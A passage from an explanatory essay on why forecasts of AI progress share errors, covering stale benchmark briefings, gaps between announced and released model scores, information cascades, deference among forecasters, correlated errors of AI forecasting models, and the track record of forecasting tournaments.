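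The Cybench calculation assumes that respondents extended a trend. Epoch AI read the reasons a few dozen of them gave and found that some simply thought the tasks were hard. A newer score might not have changed their forecasts much. Many respondents also expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test, for fear of scrutiny. Their forecasts would have been too low whatever starting score they saw.

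The gap between 35% and the true state of AI may also have been larger than 10 points. As late as May 2025, nobody had published a Cybench score for o3. On OpenAI's own hacking tests, o3 scored 58% and o1 scored 23%, so Binksmith and colleagues expected o3 to do much better than o1 on Cybench too.

Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Only 58% of the ranges for revenue and 70% of those for Cybench contained it, the two lowest of the seven figures that Epoch AI reports. For RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld, at least 85% did. Seven questions are too few to prove that the old figures were responsible, but we would expect this pattern if a shared starting point had pulled many ranges in the same direction. Correcting one line of the Cybench briefing would probably have helped more than recruiting another few hundred people.

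### What the announced o3 scores measured

FrontierMath's 24% was an estimate. OpenAI announced a score of 25.2% for o3, according to The Decoder, but the survey's rules capped the cost of running a model on the problems. The organisers therefore lowered the score to their best guess of what o3 would have achieved within that limit.

Four months later, outsiders could test the public version of o3. Epoch AI published a score of about 10% on 18 April 2025, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. A report in BusinessGhana gives Epoch AI's possible explanations for the difference, which are that OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness or more computing power, or run o3 on an earlier set of 180 problems instead of Epoch AI's 290. The report also notes that OpenAI's December results included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's.

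ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles that people find easy and AI systems used to find very hard. Its maker, the ARC Prize Foundation, tested o3 before the announcement and published the scores in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). It published its results for the released model in *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). Two further pairs of scores come from OpenAI, through Willison's notes on the announcement and Beebom's report on the release.

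| Benchmark | Announced score | Released o3 | Same model? | Same settings? | Same problems? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 25.2% | About 10% (Epoch AI) | No | Probably not | Possibly not |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7% and 87.5% | 41% and 53% (ARC Prize) | No | No | Yes |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 87.7% | 83.3% (OpenAI) | No | Unclear | Probably |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 69.1% (OpenAI) | No | Unclear | Unclear |

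None of the four rows compares the same model. OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model, adapted for chat and other products. Candid.Technology reports that Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had made it cheaper to run and more useful in general.

The ARC-AGI-1 scores show how much the settings could matter. In ARC Prize's December tests, the model scored 75.7% with six attempts at each puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. ARC Prize later estimated the cost at about $26 and $4,560 per puzzle, compared with roughly $5 for a person. OpenAI had also trained the December version on three quarters of the benchmark's public practice puzzles. It said that it had not directly trained the released version on them, and that users would get less computing power. Because all of this changed at once, we can't tell how much each change contributed to the drop in the score.

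ARC Prize also tried the released model at its highest setting, but the model returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles. It got 82% of those right, which is almost useless as an estimate for all 100 because the puzzles it finished first tended to be easier.

Despite the lower scores, the announcement could still help forecasters, because a score that takes an unusual amount of computing power can show what ordinary products will do later. By the end of 2025, the best model had reached 40.7% on FrontierMath in Epoch AI's own testing, above OpenAI's 25.2%. Forecasters go wrong when they treat such a score as something the products can already achieve.

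Starting from too high a score could account for roughly half of the 10-point overestimate by respondents who answered after o3's announcement. They expected the score to rise by about 27 points, from 24% to 51%. But the survey used Epoch AI's tests to decide the outcome, and Epoch AI's highest score for o3 is 18.7%. The same rise from 18.7% would have given a forecast of about 45%.

### One model, 62.7% and 99.9%

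In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation reports best scores of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

In the foundation's Standard harness, every model has the same minimal tools and selects which notes to carry forward from one step to the next. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features for managing long tasks, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between steps and compress the history when it gets long. Astra scored 96.7% in this harness even with its reasoning effort set to "none", much better than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

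Both scores are real, but the lower one is better for comparing models from different companies, since all the models are tested under the same conditions. The higher one may be closer to what a customer can achieve, because any developer can use the features behind it, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored with the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage did so. The apparent gain was 92 points, but 37 of them came from changing the harness. With the Standard harness for both models, the gain was 55 points, which is still very large. A forecaster who extended the trend from 7.8% to 99.9% would wrongly attribute the gain from the harness to the model.

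The figures in OpenAI's Astra announcement also changed during the launch. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement. Astra's score on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of that benchmark, stayed at 97.6%. The score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78% within three hours and was 83% the next day. Astra's lead therefore grew from about 10 points to about 20, then shrank to about 15.

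These swings amount to only a few problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 43 problems, two of them public. The percentages are consistent with scoring on the 41 private problems, of which Claude Fable 5.1 would have solved 36, then 32, then 34. Each problem is then worth 2.4 percentage points, so a difference of a few problems between runs looks large.

OpenAI told Forlini that most scores vary by a few points between runs and that its changes were meant to give the best estimate of each model's performance. Some of the changes favoured Anthropic, giving two of its models higher scores on a medical benchmark. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, said that such late changes are not unusual but that companies should report what they changed.

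OpenAI also said in the announcement that its scores were the highest "at any effort". This probably explains why Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score was 98.6% in a draft for journalists and higher in the published version. ARC Prize measured 98.6% at maximum effort with the Provider Adapter harness, but 99.9% at the lower "high" setting.

Reporting the maximum makes scores slightly too high on average. Suppose a model's true score is the same at six effort settings, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the six measurements will be about 2.5 points too high on average. All forecasters who use the published figure share this error. The error matters less for trends if companies always report the maximum of the same number of runs, since each score is then too high by a similar amount.

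### What companies publish, and when

A company can describe every test it mentions accurately and still give outsiders a misleading picture. Suppose it tests a new model on ten benchmarks. The average gain is 10 points, with a standard deviation of 5 points across benchmarks, and the company publishes only the three largest gains. If the gains follow a normal distribution, those three will average about 15 points. A thousand forecasters relying on them would all start with the same overestimate of about 5 points. They could correct it if they knew how many tests the company had run and how it chose which to publish, or if the company always reported the same ten benchmarks.

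Delays in announcing results can instead make forecasts too conservative. In early December 2024, the best published FrontierMath score was 2%, but OpenAI was about to announce a score of 25%. The early respondents' forecasts were too low at least partly because people outside OpenAI couldn't use its unpublished result. If outsiders see every advance three months late and extend the trend without allowing for the delay, all their forecast dates will be three months too late.

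Epoch AI tested the released model nearly four months after OpenAI published the score. The survey had closed long before that test, so none of its respondents could check their starting point against an outside test of o3 on FrontierMath.

Outside testing doesn't fully solve this, because the company may choose what the outsiders test. ARC Prize itself tested o3 on puzzles that OpenAI couldn't see, but at the two levels of computing power that OpenAI had requested. The scores were sound, but the public never got the model or the settings that were tested.

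Companies also choose which outside results to repeat. OpenAI's announcement of Astra quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, who said the model had effectively reached human parity on ARC-AGI-3 because it needed fewer actions than people on 96% of levels. That comparison comes from the Provider Adapter harness. In its own post, ARC Prize adds that it isn't claiming Astra is AGI, and that the games don't represent the complexity of the real world.

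Four of the survey's questions asked how OpenAI would rate the risks of its own models, so respondents had to predict both what the models could do and what OpenAI would say about them. In April 2025 OpenAI changed its rating system and dropped persuasion as a category, so the question about persuasion could never be answered. Binksmith and colleagues expected the question about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to become unanswerable too, but Epoch AI later counted it as a yes. Respondents had given a yes a 30% chance. Epoch AI thinks they put it that low mainly because they underestimated how much AI could help people without expertise, and to a small extent because they expected OpenAI to understate the risk.

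## Do forecasters copy one another or consult the same AI models?

While the AI Digest survey was still open, Cotra and other well-known forecasters shared their answers on Twitter, so later respondents could have copied them. Even a forecaster who reasons correctly from other people's answers can ignore evidence of her own that would have helped later forecasters.

### How an information cascade starts

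Economists call this an information cascade. *Agenda setting and The Emperor's New Clothes* (Richardson, Davis and Keil, 2023) cites 1992 descriptions of it by Banerjee and by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, and illustrates it with people choosing between two burger restaurants. The same process applies to forecasts.

Suppose people announce in turn whether an AI milestone will arrive before 2030. Nobody leans either way at the start. Each person then gets a private piece of evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time. They hear the earlier answers but not the evidence behind them.

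1. The first forecaster's evidence points to yes, so she says yes.
2. The second can tell from this what her evidence was. His own also points to yes, so he says yes. (If it had pointed to no, the two pieces would have cancelled out. Assume that he would then have gone with his own.)
3. The third has evidence that points to no. But she knows that the first two both had evidence for yes, so her odds in favour of yes are 7/3 × 7/3 × 3/7 = 7/3, or 70%. She says yes.
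4. The fourth knows that the third would have said yes whatever her evidence was, so her answer tells him nothing. He is in the same position as she was and says yes too, as does everyone after him.

Although nobody has made a mistake, 300 people may now agree because of only two pieces of evidence. A reader should be about 84% confident in their answer, as if only the first two had spoken. The majority answer among 21 people who hadn't heard each other would have been right 97% of the time.

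### How well published forecasts fit

Forecasts of AI progress appear one after another, and most forecasters can see what others have published. But they usually give a year or a probability, which conveys more than a yes or no. In the example, the third forecaster would have given yes a probability of 70% if her evidence was against it and 93% if her evidence was for it. If she had published that number, the fourth could have worked out which way her evidence pointed and added his own, and the cascade would not have started.

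Rounding brings back some of the problem. Metaculus users, for example, often forecast in multiples of 5, so a small piece of evidence that should move someone from 71% to 72% may not change the published forecast.

Many forecasters also explain their reasons, and they can change their forecasts later. Both make a cascade easier to break, because it is based on so little evidence. Suppose a new benchmark result is three times as likely if the milestone will not arrive before 2030 as if it will. The odds for yes fall from about 5.4, their value after the first two answers, to 1.8. The next person with private evidence for no reaches odds of about 0.8 and says no, so her answer again reveals her private evidence.

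In the example, everyone also has separate evidence. But forecasters who all start from METR's time horizons can agree without copying one another, so their agreement alone doesn't show that a cascade has happened.

If forecasters did copy one another, readers might not allow for it. Richardson and colleagues review experiments in which participants judged whether an urn held mostly red or mostly blue balls, based on what several informants had concluded. Participants trusted a unanimous verdict just as much when the informants had heard one another as when each had answered privately. When experimenters asked outright which kind of verdict was more informative, 35% to 40% chose each kind and the rest saw no difference.

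People can also agree in public while disagreeing in private. Richardson and colleagues asked participants to imagine five engineers voting in turn on two model airplanes. Four privately prefer the blue one, but the fifth votes first and chooses the yellow one. In some versions, this first voter is very popular. Participants recognised that the others' votes might then differ from their real opinions, and they trusted a consensus more if they thought it reflected what the voters believed.

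### Whose timelines people borrow

Sam Clarke suspected that something similar was happening with AI timelines, meaning estimates of when advanced AI will arrive. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022), Clarke argued that many people report a timeline but few have worked one out themselves. People might therefore be treating one another's views as independent when those views all come from perhaps ten people. This would make them too confident, and they could come to think the question was more or less settled.

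Clarke suspected this and ran a survey in October 2022 to learn more. It asked users of the online forums LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum whom they deferred to most, second most and third most on AI timelines. Clarke and McCaffary (2023) report 91 responses in *Deference on AI timelines*. The two most common answers were Ajeya Cotra and the respondents themselves, meaning they relied on their own impression. Each came up at least twice as often as any other answer. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, each named at least about twice as often as anyone below them. Clarke and McCaffary put Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky in one cluster because their views depended on similar assumptions or arguments.

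The results only partly support Clarke. A few people dominated the answers, and some of them were not independent of each other, but many respondents said they relied on themselves. One commenter suggested that some of these respondents may have overstated their independence, because it can be embarrassing to admit having no view of one's own. Another suspected that some of the people named less often deferred to those named more often, which would mean there was more deference than the survey shows.

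The sample is also a problem, since anyone could respond and the respondents probably weren't typical even of forum users. The survey had no question about how much weight they gave each person. It is four years old and predates the release of ChatGPT and METR's first published time horizons. Some of the same people are still influential, though, since Cotra and Kokotajlo are two of the three forecasters whose views Ord suggests blending.

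A comment on Clarke's post describes how deference can hide a common source. In 2018, more than a dozen people told the commenter that AI would soon reach a certain capability. When asked why, they said smart people they trusted were saying so. The commenter asked a couple of those people, who had heard it from others and from Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. AI did reach the capability about a year later, so the people who deferred to Hassabis were right to trust him. But a listener who counted them as a dozen independent forecasters would have been far too confident.

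Copying may be less common on forecasting platforms. An informal check of Metaculus found little evidence of herding, and no sign that it increased with the number of forecasters. However, users did seem to favor the current median, even after the check allowed for their preference for multiples of 5. Some may have copied the median, while others may have reached a similar number and seen no reason to differ. The check covered Metaculus users in general, so people who forecast AI there may behave differently.

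### Stating a view before and after deference

Some people in these forums keep two estimates. Their "independent impression" is what they would believe from the evidence and arguments alone, while their "all-things-considered" view also takes into account what other people believe and how trustworthy those people are. The all-things-considered view is usually the better guide for one's own decisions, but independent impressions are more useful to someone combining several people's forecasts.

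Suppose a famous forecaster says 2030, and three other people have independent impressions of 2040, 2044 and 2046. Each of the three moves halfway towards the famous forecaster and publishes only the result: 2035, 2037 and 2038. A reader who averages all four published dates gets 2035. If the three had published their impressions instead, the average would have been 2040. The reader thinks she has given everyone a weight of 25%, but the famous forecaster has 62.5%.

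If the three say whom they deferred to and by how much, she can undo the adjustment. Clarke suggests that people who haven't formed their own view should at least name the person they are relying on, and that anyone who asks about a timeline should also ask where it came from.

The two estimates are hard to separate in practice. One commenter on the post points out that people may think they are responding to a technical argument when they are really trusting the person who made it. Independent impressions can also be statistically correlated. Clarke counts a view as someone's own if another person's argument persuaded them, so a thousand people who accept the same flawed argument can share its error and still have independent impressions in his sense.

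### Do different AI models make different mistakes?

Forecasters can also share errors by asking the same AI model. Sarma and colleagues describe forecasting with language models as an emerging method, and mention ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark that compares the models with superforecasters. Asking several companies' models might seem to provide several opinions.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested this with 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus whose answers were already known. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave a probability for every question. Spiro defined the error as the probability minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The errors of GPT-4o and Claude had a correlation of 0.82, and the other two pairs had correlations of 0.75 and 0.74. The mean was 0.77, so by the effective-number formula the three models are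 worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. (Spiro says 1.3.)

Some of the models had probably seen some of the answers in training. Spiro flagged the 27% of questions that all three models got right with extreme confidence. Leaving these out barely changed the mean correlation, which was 0.78 without them.

More seriously, this way of measuring errors makes forecasters look more alike than they are. Suppose two people forecast the probability of heads for a series of coin tosses. Both should say 50% every time, but each independently misses that figure by a random 10 points or so. Both forecasts are then about 50 points too low when the coin lands heads and about 50 points too high when it lands tails, so their errors have a correlation of 0.96.

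The Metaculus community's score allows a rough correction for unpredictable outcomes. The Brier score is the average squared error, so lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The three models scored between 0.16 and 0.18, while the community scored 0.084. If the community made no avoidable mistakes, its whole score was due to unpredictable outcomes. Subtracting 0.084 from both the variance and the covariance of the models' errors then lowers the mean correlation from 0.77 to about 0.5, and the three models would be worth about 1.5 independent forecasters. The correction is only approximate, partly because unpredictable outcomes don't add to a model's error if it has already seen the answer.

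The models were also old when Spiro's paper came out in May 2026, and the questions covered many subjects, such as geopolitics, health and economics, so the figure may not hold for current models asked about AI progress.

### Newer models

The studies with newer models point in the same direction, but none gives a figure directly comparable with Spiro's 0.77.

Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, tested five models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, on 113 Metaculus questions from 2025. The best combination of five forecasts per question was two from a model they had trained for forecasting and one each from GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, replacing Grok 4 with the best alternative lowered the score by 1.7 points. Replacing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered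 it by less than 0.1, because each could largely substitute for the other.

Grok 4 was the third most accurate model on its own, but its predictions were less like the others'. Aitchison and colleagues measured how similar the predictions were, not how correlated their errors were. They work at Mantic, a company that builds AI forecasting systems, and they advise treating the ranking as more reliable than the exact point differences.

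Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 language models, among them GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, about 94 questions that resolved after the models' training data ended. A simple statistical model, fitted on earlier questions, set the weight given to each language model. The weights tended to be larger for language models whose errors were less like the others' (a rank correlation of 0.48) and were almost unrelated to accuracy (−0.08).

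The models couldn't search the internet, and they did badly. Compared with always answering 50%, their plain average was worse, with a Brier score of 0.313, and the weighted combination was only slightly better, at 0.241. Douven's results show that averaging similar models can fail, but few people would want to rely on the forecasts being averaged.

Adding more models can make the result worse. In *Diverse by Reasoning*, Chetlapalli, Liao and colleagues (2026) grouped 25 models by how they reasoned through 350 questions on other subjects, then picked the most typical model from each of three groups. Those three beat a vote of all 25 on two forecasting benchmarks. Choosing the models that differed most from each other worked less consistently, perhaps because some models differ from the rest only in being wrong.

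The models may be alike partly because companies train them on much of the same text, but later training also seems to matter. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested small open models on questions about common misconceptions. The correlation between errors was about 0.68 for copies of the same model and 0.40 for models from different families. For one model, the correlation between copies was 0.56 before preference optimisation, a stage of training that makes a model favour the kinds of answers people prefer, and 0.80 afterwards. A larger version of the model showed a similar rise.

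Begin and colleagues used quiz questions, on which a wrong answer is a real mistake rather than bad luck, so unpredictable outcomes don't inflate their correlations. But models trained on human writing would be especially likely to make the same mistakes on questions about common misconceptions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) also cites two 2025 studies that found that more capable models make more correlated errors, so better models may not bring more independent opinions.

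### AI forecasts that repeat human ones

An AI model can also get its forecast from people. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about AI progress. Since May 2023, people on Manifold had been betting on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and explaining their reasoning. Those bets and explanations could have been in a model's training data, or the model could find them by searching. If the model's forecast matched the human one, it might only have copied it.

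Paleka and colleagues add that ForecastBench scores models on unresolved questions against the human crowd's forecast, so a model can get an excellent score on those questions just by looking up the crowd's answer. They suggest measuring how much a model improves on the crowd instead.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, compares AI forecasts with the prediction-market prices given to the systems. In earlier tests, the best AI forecaster had the market price in its prompt and scored 0.109 on the Brier scale, where lower is better. Repeating the price would have scored 0.096. AIA Forecaster scored 0.075 with the price, so it improved on the market's forecast. Its developers also blocked the largest prediction-market sites from its searches.

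Someone forecasting AGI might see a Metaculus forecast of 2033, ask a chatbot for a second opinion, and get 2033 or 2034. If the chatbot found the Metaculus page and mostly repeated it, she has learned almost nothing new. If she then publishes a forecast of 2033, another chatbot may find it and treat it as further support. As a precaution, she could ask the chatbot which forecasts it has seen, though a model can't reliably report what was in its training data.

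Douven lists Gemini Pro's training data as ending in about January 2025. If the model doesn't search, everyone who asks it about AI progress without giving it newer evidence will get the same out-of-date starting point, as the AI Digest respondents did when their briefing gave an old Cybench score.

### Have human forecasts moved towards the models' errors?

Spiro also checked whether the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had changed human forecasts. For 179 Metaculus questions open at the time, Spiro compared the community's last forecast before that November with its first from February 2023 onwards. The forecasts had shifted slightly towards the three models' predictions. But people and models can both move towards the truth as evidence comes in, so Spiro also allowed for how far each forecast had been from the eventual outcome.

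After this adjustment, there was no clear sign that the models had influenced anyone. When the models' forecast was 10 points above the community's, the community's forecast rose by about 0.2 points, with a 95% interval from a 0.3-point fall to a 0.7-point rise. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect that small, so it can't rule one out. The comparison covers only the first few months of ChatGPT, and the three models came out later, so nobody could have consulted them. Metaculus users were also much more accurate than the models and had little reason to copy them, though less experienced forecasters might behave differently.

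On technology questions, the models' probabilities were on average 25 points too high, and so were the community's before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. Spiro thinks the models learned their biases from human writing. If so, a person who consults a model may find her own mistake confirmed. After November 2022, the community's forecasts on technology were on average 8 points too low. These figures come from only 16 questions before that date and eight after it, so the change could easily be chance.

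### A cascade with a shared AI adviser

Suppose some of the forecasters in the earlier example consult the same AI instead of gathering their own evidence, and nobody can see which ones. A run of identical answers could be many separate confirmations or one AI forecast repeated many times. Sensible observers should find such a run less convincing and rely more on their own evidence than they would in an ordinary cascade.

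The benefit of a shared AI depends on how accurate it is. If it is less accurate than people's own evidence, those who use it soon start following the crowd instead. Their answers then add no new information, and the risk that everyone settles on the wrong answer rises as more people use the AI.

If the AI is accurate enough, its users will contradict the crowd whenever its answer differs from the crowd's. Everyone else can work out that only the AI could have made these users so confident, and follows them. The whole group is then wrong exactly when the AI is wrong. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the group is wrong 10% of the time, compared with about 16% in the example without AI.

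Between these two cases, a more accurate AI can sometimes make the group less accurate. Its advice is then good enough to interrupt a run of matching answers but not to determine what the group concludes, and the order in which people speak has more influence on the outcome. In this model, as in the ordinary cascade, people choose between two answers and never revise them, so the model fits published forecasts of AI only loosely.

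### Can AI errors offset human ones?

An AI would be most useful to a forecaster if its dates tended to be too late when hers were too early. The table shows what she gains by combining her date with the AI's when her typical error is 10 years and neither forecast is biased. In each case she uses the weights that give the smallest error.

| Error correlation | AI's typical error | Best weight for the AI | Typical error of the combination |
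|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 10 years | 50% | 5.9 years |
| 0.2 | 10 years | 50% | 7.7 years |
| 0.77 | 10 years | 50% | 9.4 years |
| −0.3 | 15 years | 35% | 7.0 years |
| 0.2 | 15 years | 26% | 9.0 years |
| 0.77 | 15 years | −16% | 9.9 years |

The negative weight in the last row means she should move slightly *away* from the AI's date. When the AI is much too early, she is probably somewhat too early too, and she can use the gap between the two dates to tell which way to correct. Douven's statistical model also used this, giving negative weights to nine of the 15 models.

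In practice, she rarely knows how accurate the AI is. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) asked when someone without this knowledge can still be sure of benefiting from the AI's forecasts. If the errors are negatively correlated and the AI's forecasts have a minimum connection to the truth, giving the AI a small positive weight always helps. If the errors are positively correlated, the AI also has to be accurate enough. In the example with a correlation of 0.77, a positive weight helps only if the AI's typical error is below 13 years (10 / 0.77), so she would need to know that the error is below this limit before she could safely give the AI any weight.

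Byun and Wilder then measured the correlation for GPT-5 models on two datasets. It was 0.22 on forecasts of the results of 43 social science experiments and 0.96 on ForecastBench. The ForecastBench figure is hard to interpret because the human forecasts in the same data had a mean squared error of 0.514, about twice what always answering 50% would give.

Byun and Wilder also tried to make the models more complementary by changing the prompt, for example by telling a model to predict and correct human errors. The correlation became negative only when they asked for contrarian reasoning about the social science experiments, falling from 0.22 to −0.34. The model's error rose by 23%, but combining its forecasts with the human ones still reduced the human error by about 6%, compared with 3% under the ordinary prompt. On ForecastBench, the same approach roughly halved the correlation but barely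 improved the combined forecast. They conclude that developers may have to train models specifically to provide what people are missing.

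## Have forecasters of AI progress been wrong in the same direction?

To correct for other people's errors, a forecaster has to know whether those errors are usually too high or too low. Forecasters have mostly underestimated progress on AI benchmarks since 2021, though a few surprising results account for much of that pattern. On other measures, they have often overestimated progress.

### Errors in both directions before 2021

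In 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers when AI would reach various milestones. In a 2023 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra finds their answers reasonably well calibrated overall, but progress was slower than they expected in games and robotics and faster in language and programming.

If anything, Metaculus users expected AI progress to be slightly faster than it was. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions that found weak and inconclusive signs of this bias. It also looked at 34 resolved questions from a small Metaculus tournament in late 2019 and early 2020, and found no bias in either direction.

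### Jacob Steinhardt's benchmark contest

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI performance on four benchmarks from the prediction platform Hypermind. Some 60 to 70 people predicted the best score on each benchmark at the end of June in each of the next four years. MATH contains competition maths problems, MMLU contains multiple-choice exams up to professional level, and Something Something v2 contains videos to classify. The fourth benchmark, a version of CIFAR-10, measures robustness, which is how well a model recognises images altered to fool it.

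| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 points too low |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 points too low |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2.3 points too low |
| CIFAR-10 (robustness) | 70.4% | 66.6% | 3.8 points too high |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. The prizes were small, averaging about $20 per person per question, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a range people could give, but forecasters without those limits were surprised too. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score for 2026. The group gave only about a one-in-four chance that it would exceed 50.3%, the score reached four years earlier. Steinhardt himself had found Hypermind's MATH forecasts surprisingly high.

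All these people were wrong in the same direction, but about a single event. Google's Minerva model raised the best MATH score from about 7% to 50.3%, and Google published the result on the day the question closed. If the question had closed one day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been about six points too high.

After that surprise, some forecasters did much better. In July 2022 Steinhardt published forecasts for the following June, and *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) compares them with other people's. His median forecast was slightly too high for MATH, where the best score was 69.6% (the 41st percentile of his forecast), and slightly too low for MMLU, where it was 86.4% (the 66th percentile). Metaculus users made similar forecasts and did marginally better. Hypermind's forecasters made theirs a month later and were again far too low on MMLU.

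A commenter who had taken part in the Hypermind contest suspected that its display of current scores led less informed forecasters to predict lower scores. The same person did not forecast on the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's result months before the public did. Some of the error that public forecasters shared was therefore about a score that already existed but was not yet public.

### The Metaculus AI tournament

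Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, commissioned a larger set of questions from Metaculus in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) checked the combined forecasts for bias by noting where the true value for each question fell in the predicted distribution. If the forecasts are unbiased and well calibrated, the true values should be spread evenly from the bottom of the distributions to the top.

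Across all the questions taken together, forecasters were wrong in the same direction, but this overall result hid opposite errors that cancelled out. Forecasters expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators such as the value of technology companies, but chance could explain that error.

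Prieto doubts that AI generally exceeds forecasts on tests and falls short of them everywhere else, because some of the other measures had little to do with AI. One covered the world's top supercomputers, many of which run physical simulations. He later attributed the largest misses on computing power to a temporary rise in the price of graphics chips, which he thought pandemic shortages and demand from cryptocurrency miners could explain. If he is right, one shock to chip prices made several forecasts too optimistic, much as Minerva's result had made several forecasts of MATH too pessimistic.

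The tournament also gives a rough test of how much adding forecasters helps. Between 25 and 100 people forecast each question, and Open Philanthropy found no relationship between the number of forecasters and the accuracy of the combined forecast. If forecasters' errors were unrelated, going from 25 forecasters to 100 should halve the typical error of a plain average. If their errors had a correlation of 0.2, it would fall by only about 5%, which would be hard to detect in 69 questions.

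The result fits correlated errors but doesn't prove them. Harder questions may have attracted more forecasters, for example. An analysis of a larger set of Metaculus questions did find that accuracy improved with more forecasters.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and half specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change or nuclear weapons. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone. The organisers then put superforecasters and specialists in separate groups. Later they merged the groups, and participants could revise their forecasts after further discussion, so the final forecasts were not meant to be independent.

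In 2025 the institute published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which covers 38 questions that had resolved by the middle of that year. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four AI questions:

| AI result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
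| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated progress on all four AI questions, the superforecasters by more. The specialists didn't necessarily understand the pace of technology better, though, because they were further off on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The specialists also expected machines to remove 60 times the actual amount of carbon dioxide from the air, while the superforecasters expected 32 times the actual amount. Perhaps specialists tend to expect more of the technology they work on, which happened to make their AI forecasts more accurate.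 Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Some of the tournament's forecasts also depended on Steinhardt's contest. In the first stage, the superforecasters gave a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%, although Minerva reached 50.3% at about the time they were answering. Their later forecasts were much higher. Steinhardt reports that one participant cited the first results of his contest as a warning not to underestimate progress again. Using that evidence was sensible, but it means the final MATH forecasts did not test whether people underestimate AI progress without such a warning.

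Discussion may have made another forecast worse. Participants predicted the cost of the most expensive AI training run up to 2030. According to a commenter on Planned Obsolescence who looked up the details, the specialists' forecasts started much higher than the superforecasters' but fell after discussion, while the superforecasters' rose a little. The two groups ended at between $100 million and $180 million. Cotra expected the figure to pass $1 billion by 2025. If she was right, discussion brought the groups closer together but moved the specialists further from the correct figure. Another commenter suspected that superforecasters defer to one another because deferring has worked for them before.

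Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion didn't materially change either side's view of the long-run threats to humanity, the tournament's main subject.

The median of all participants' forecasts was more accurate than the typical individual's by about one standard deviation of individual accuracy, so participants can't all have made exactly the same errors. But there was no sign that the median was more accurate than a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't occur.

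### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

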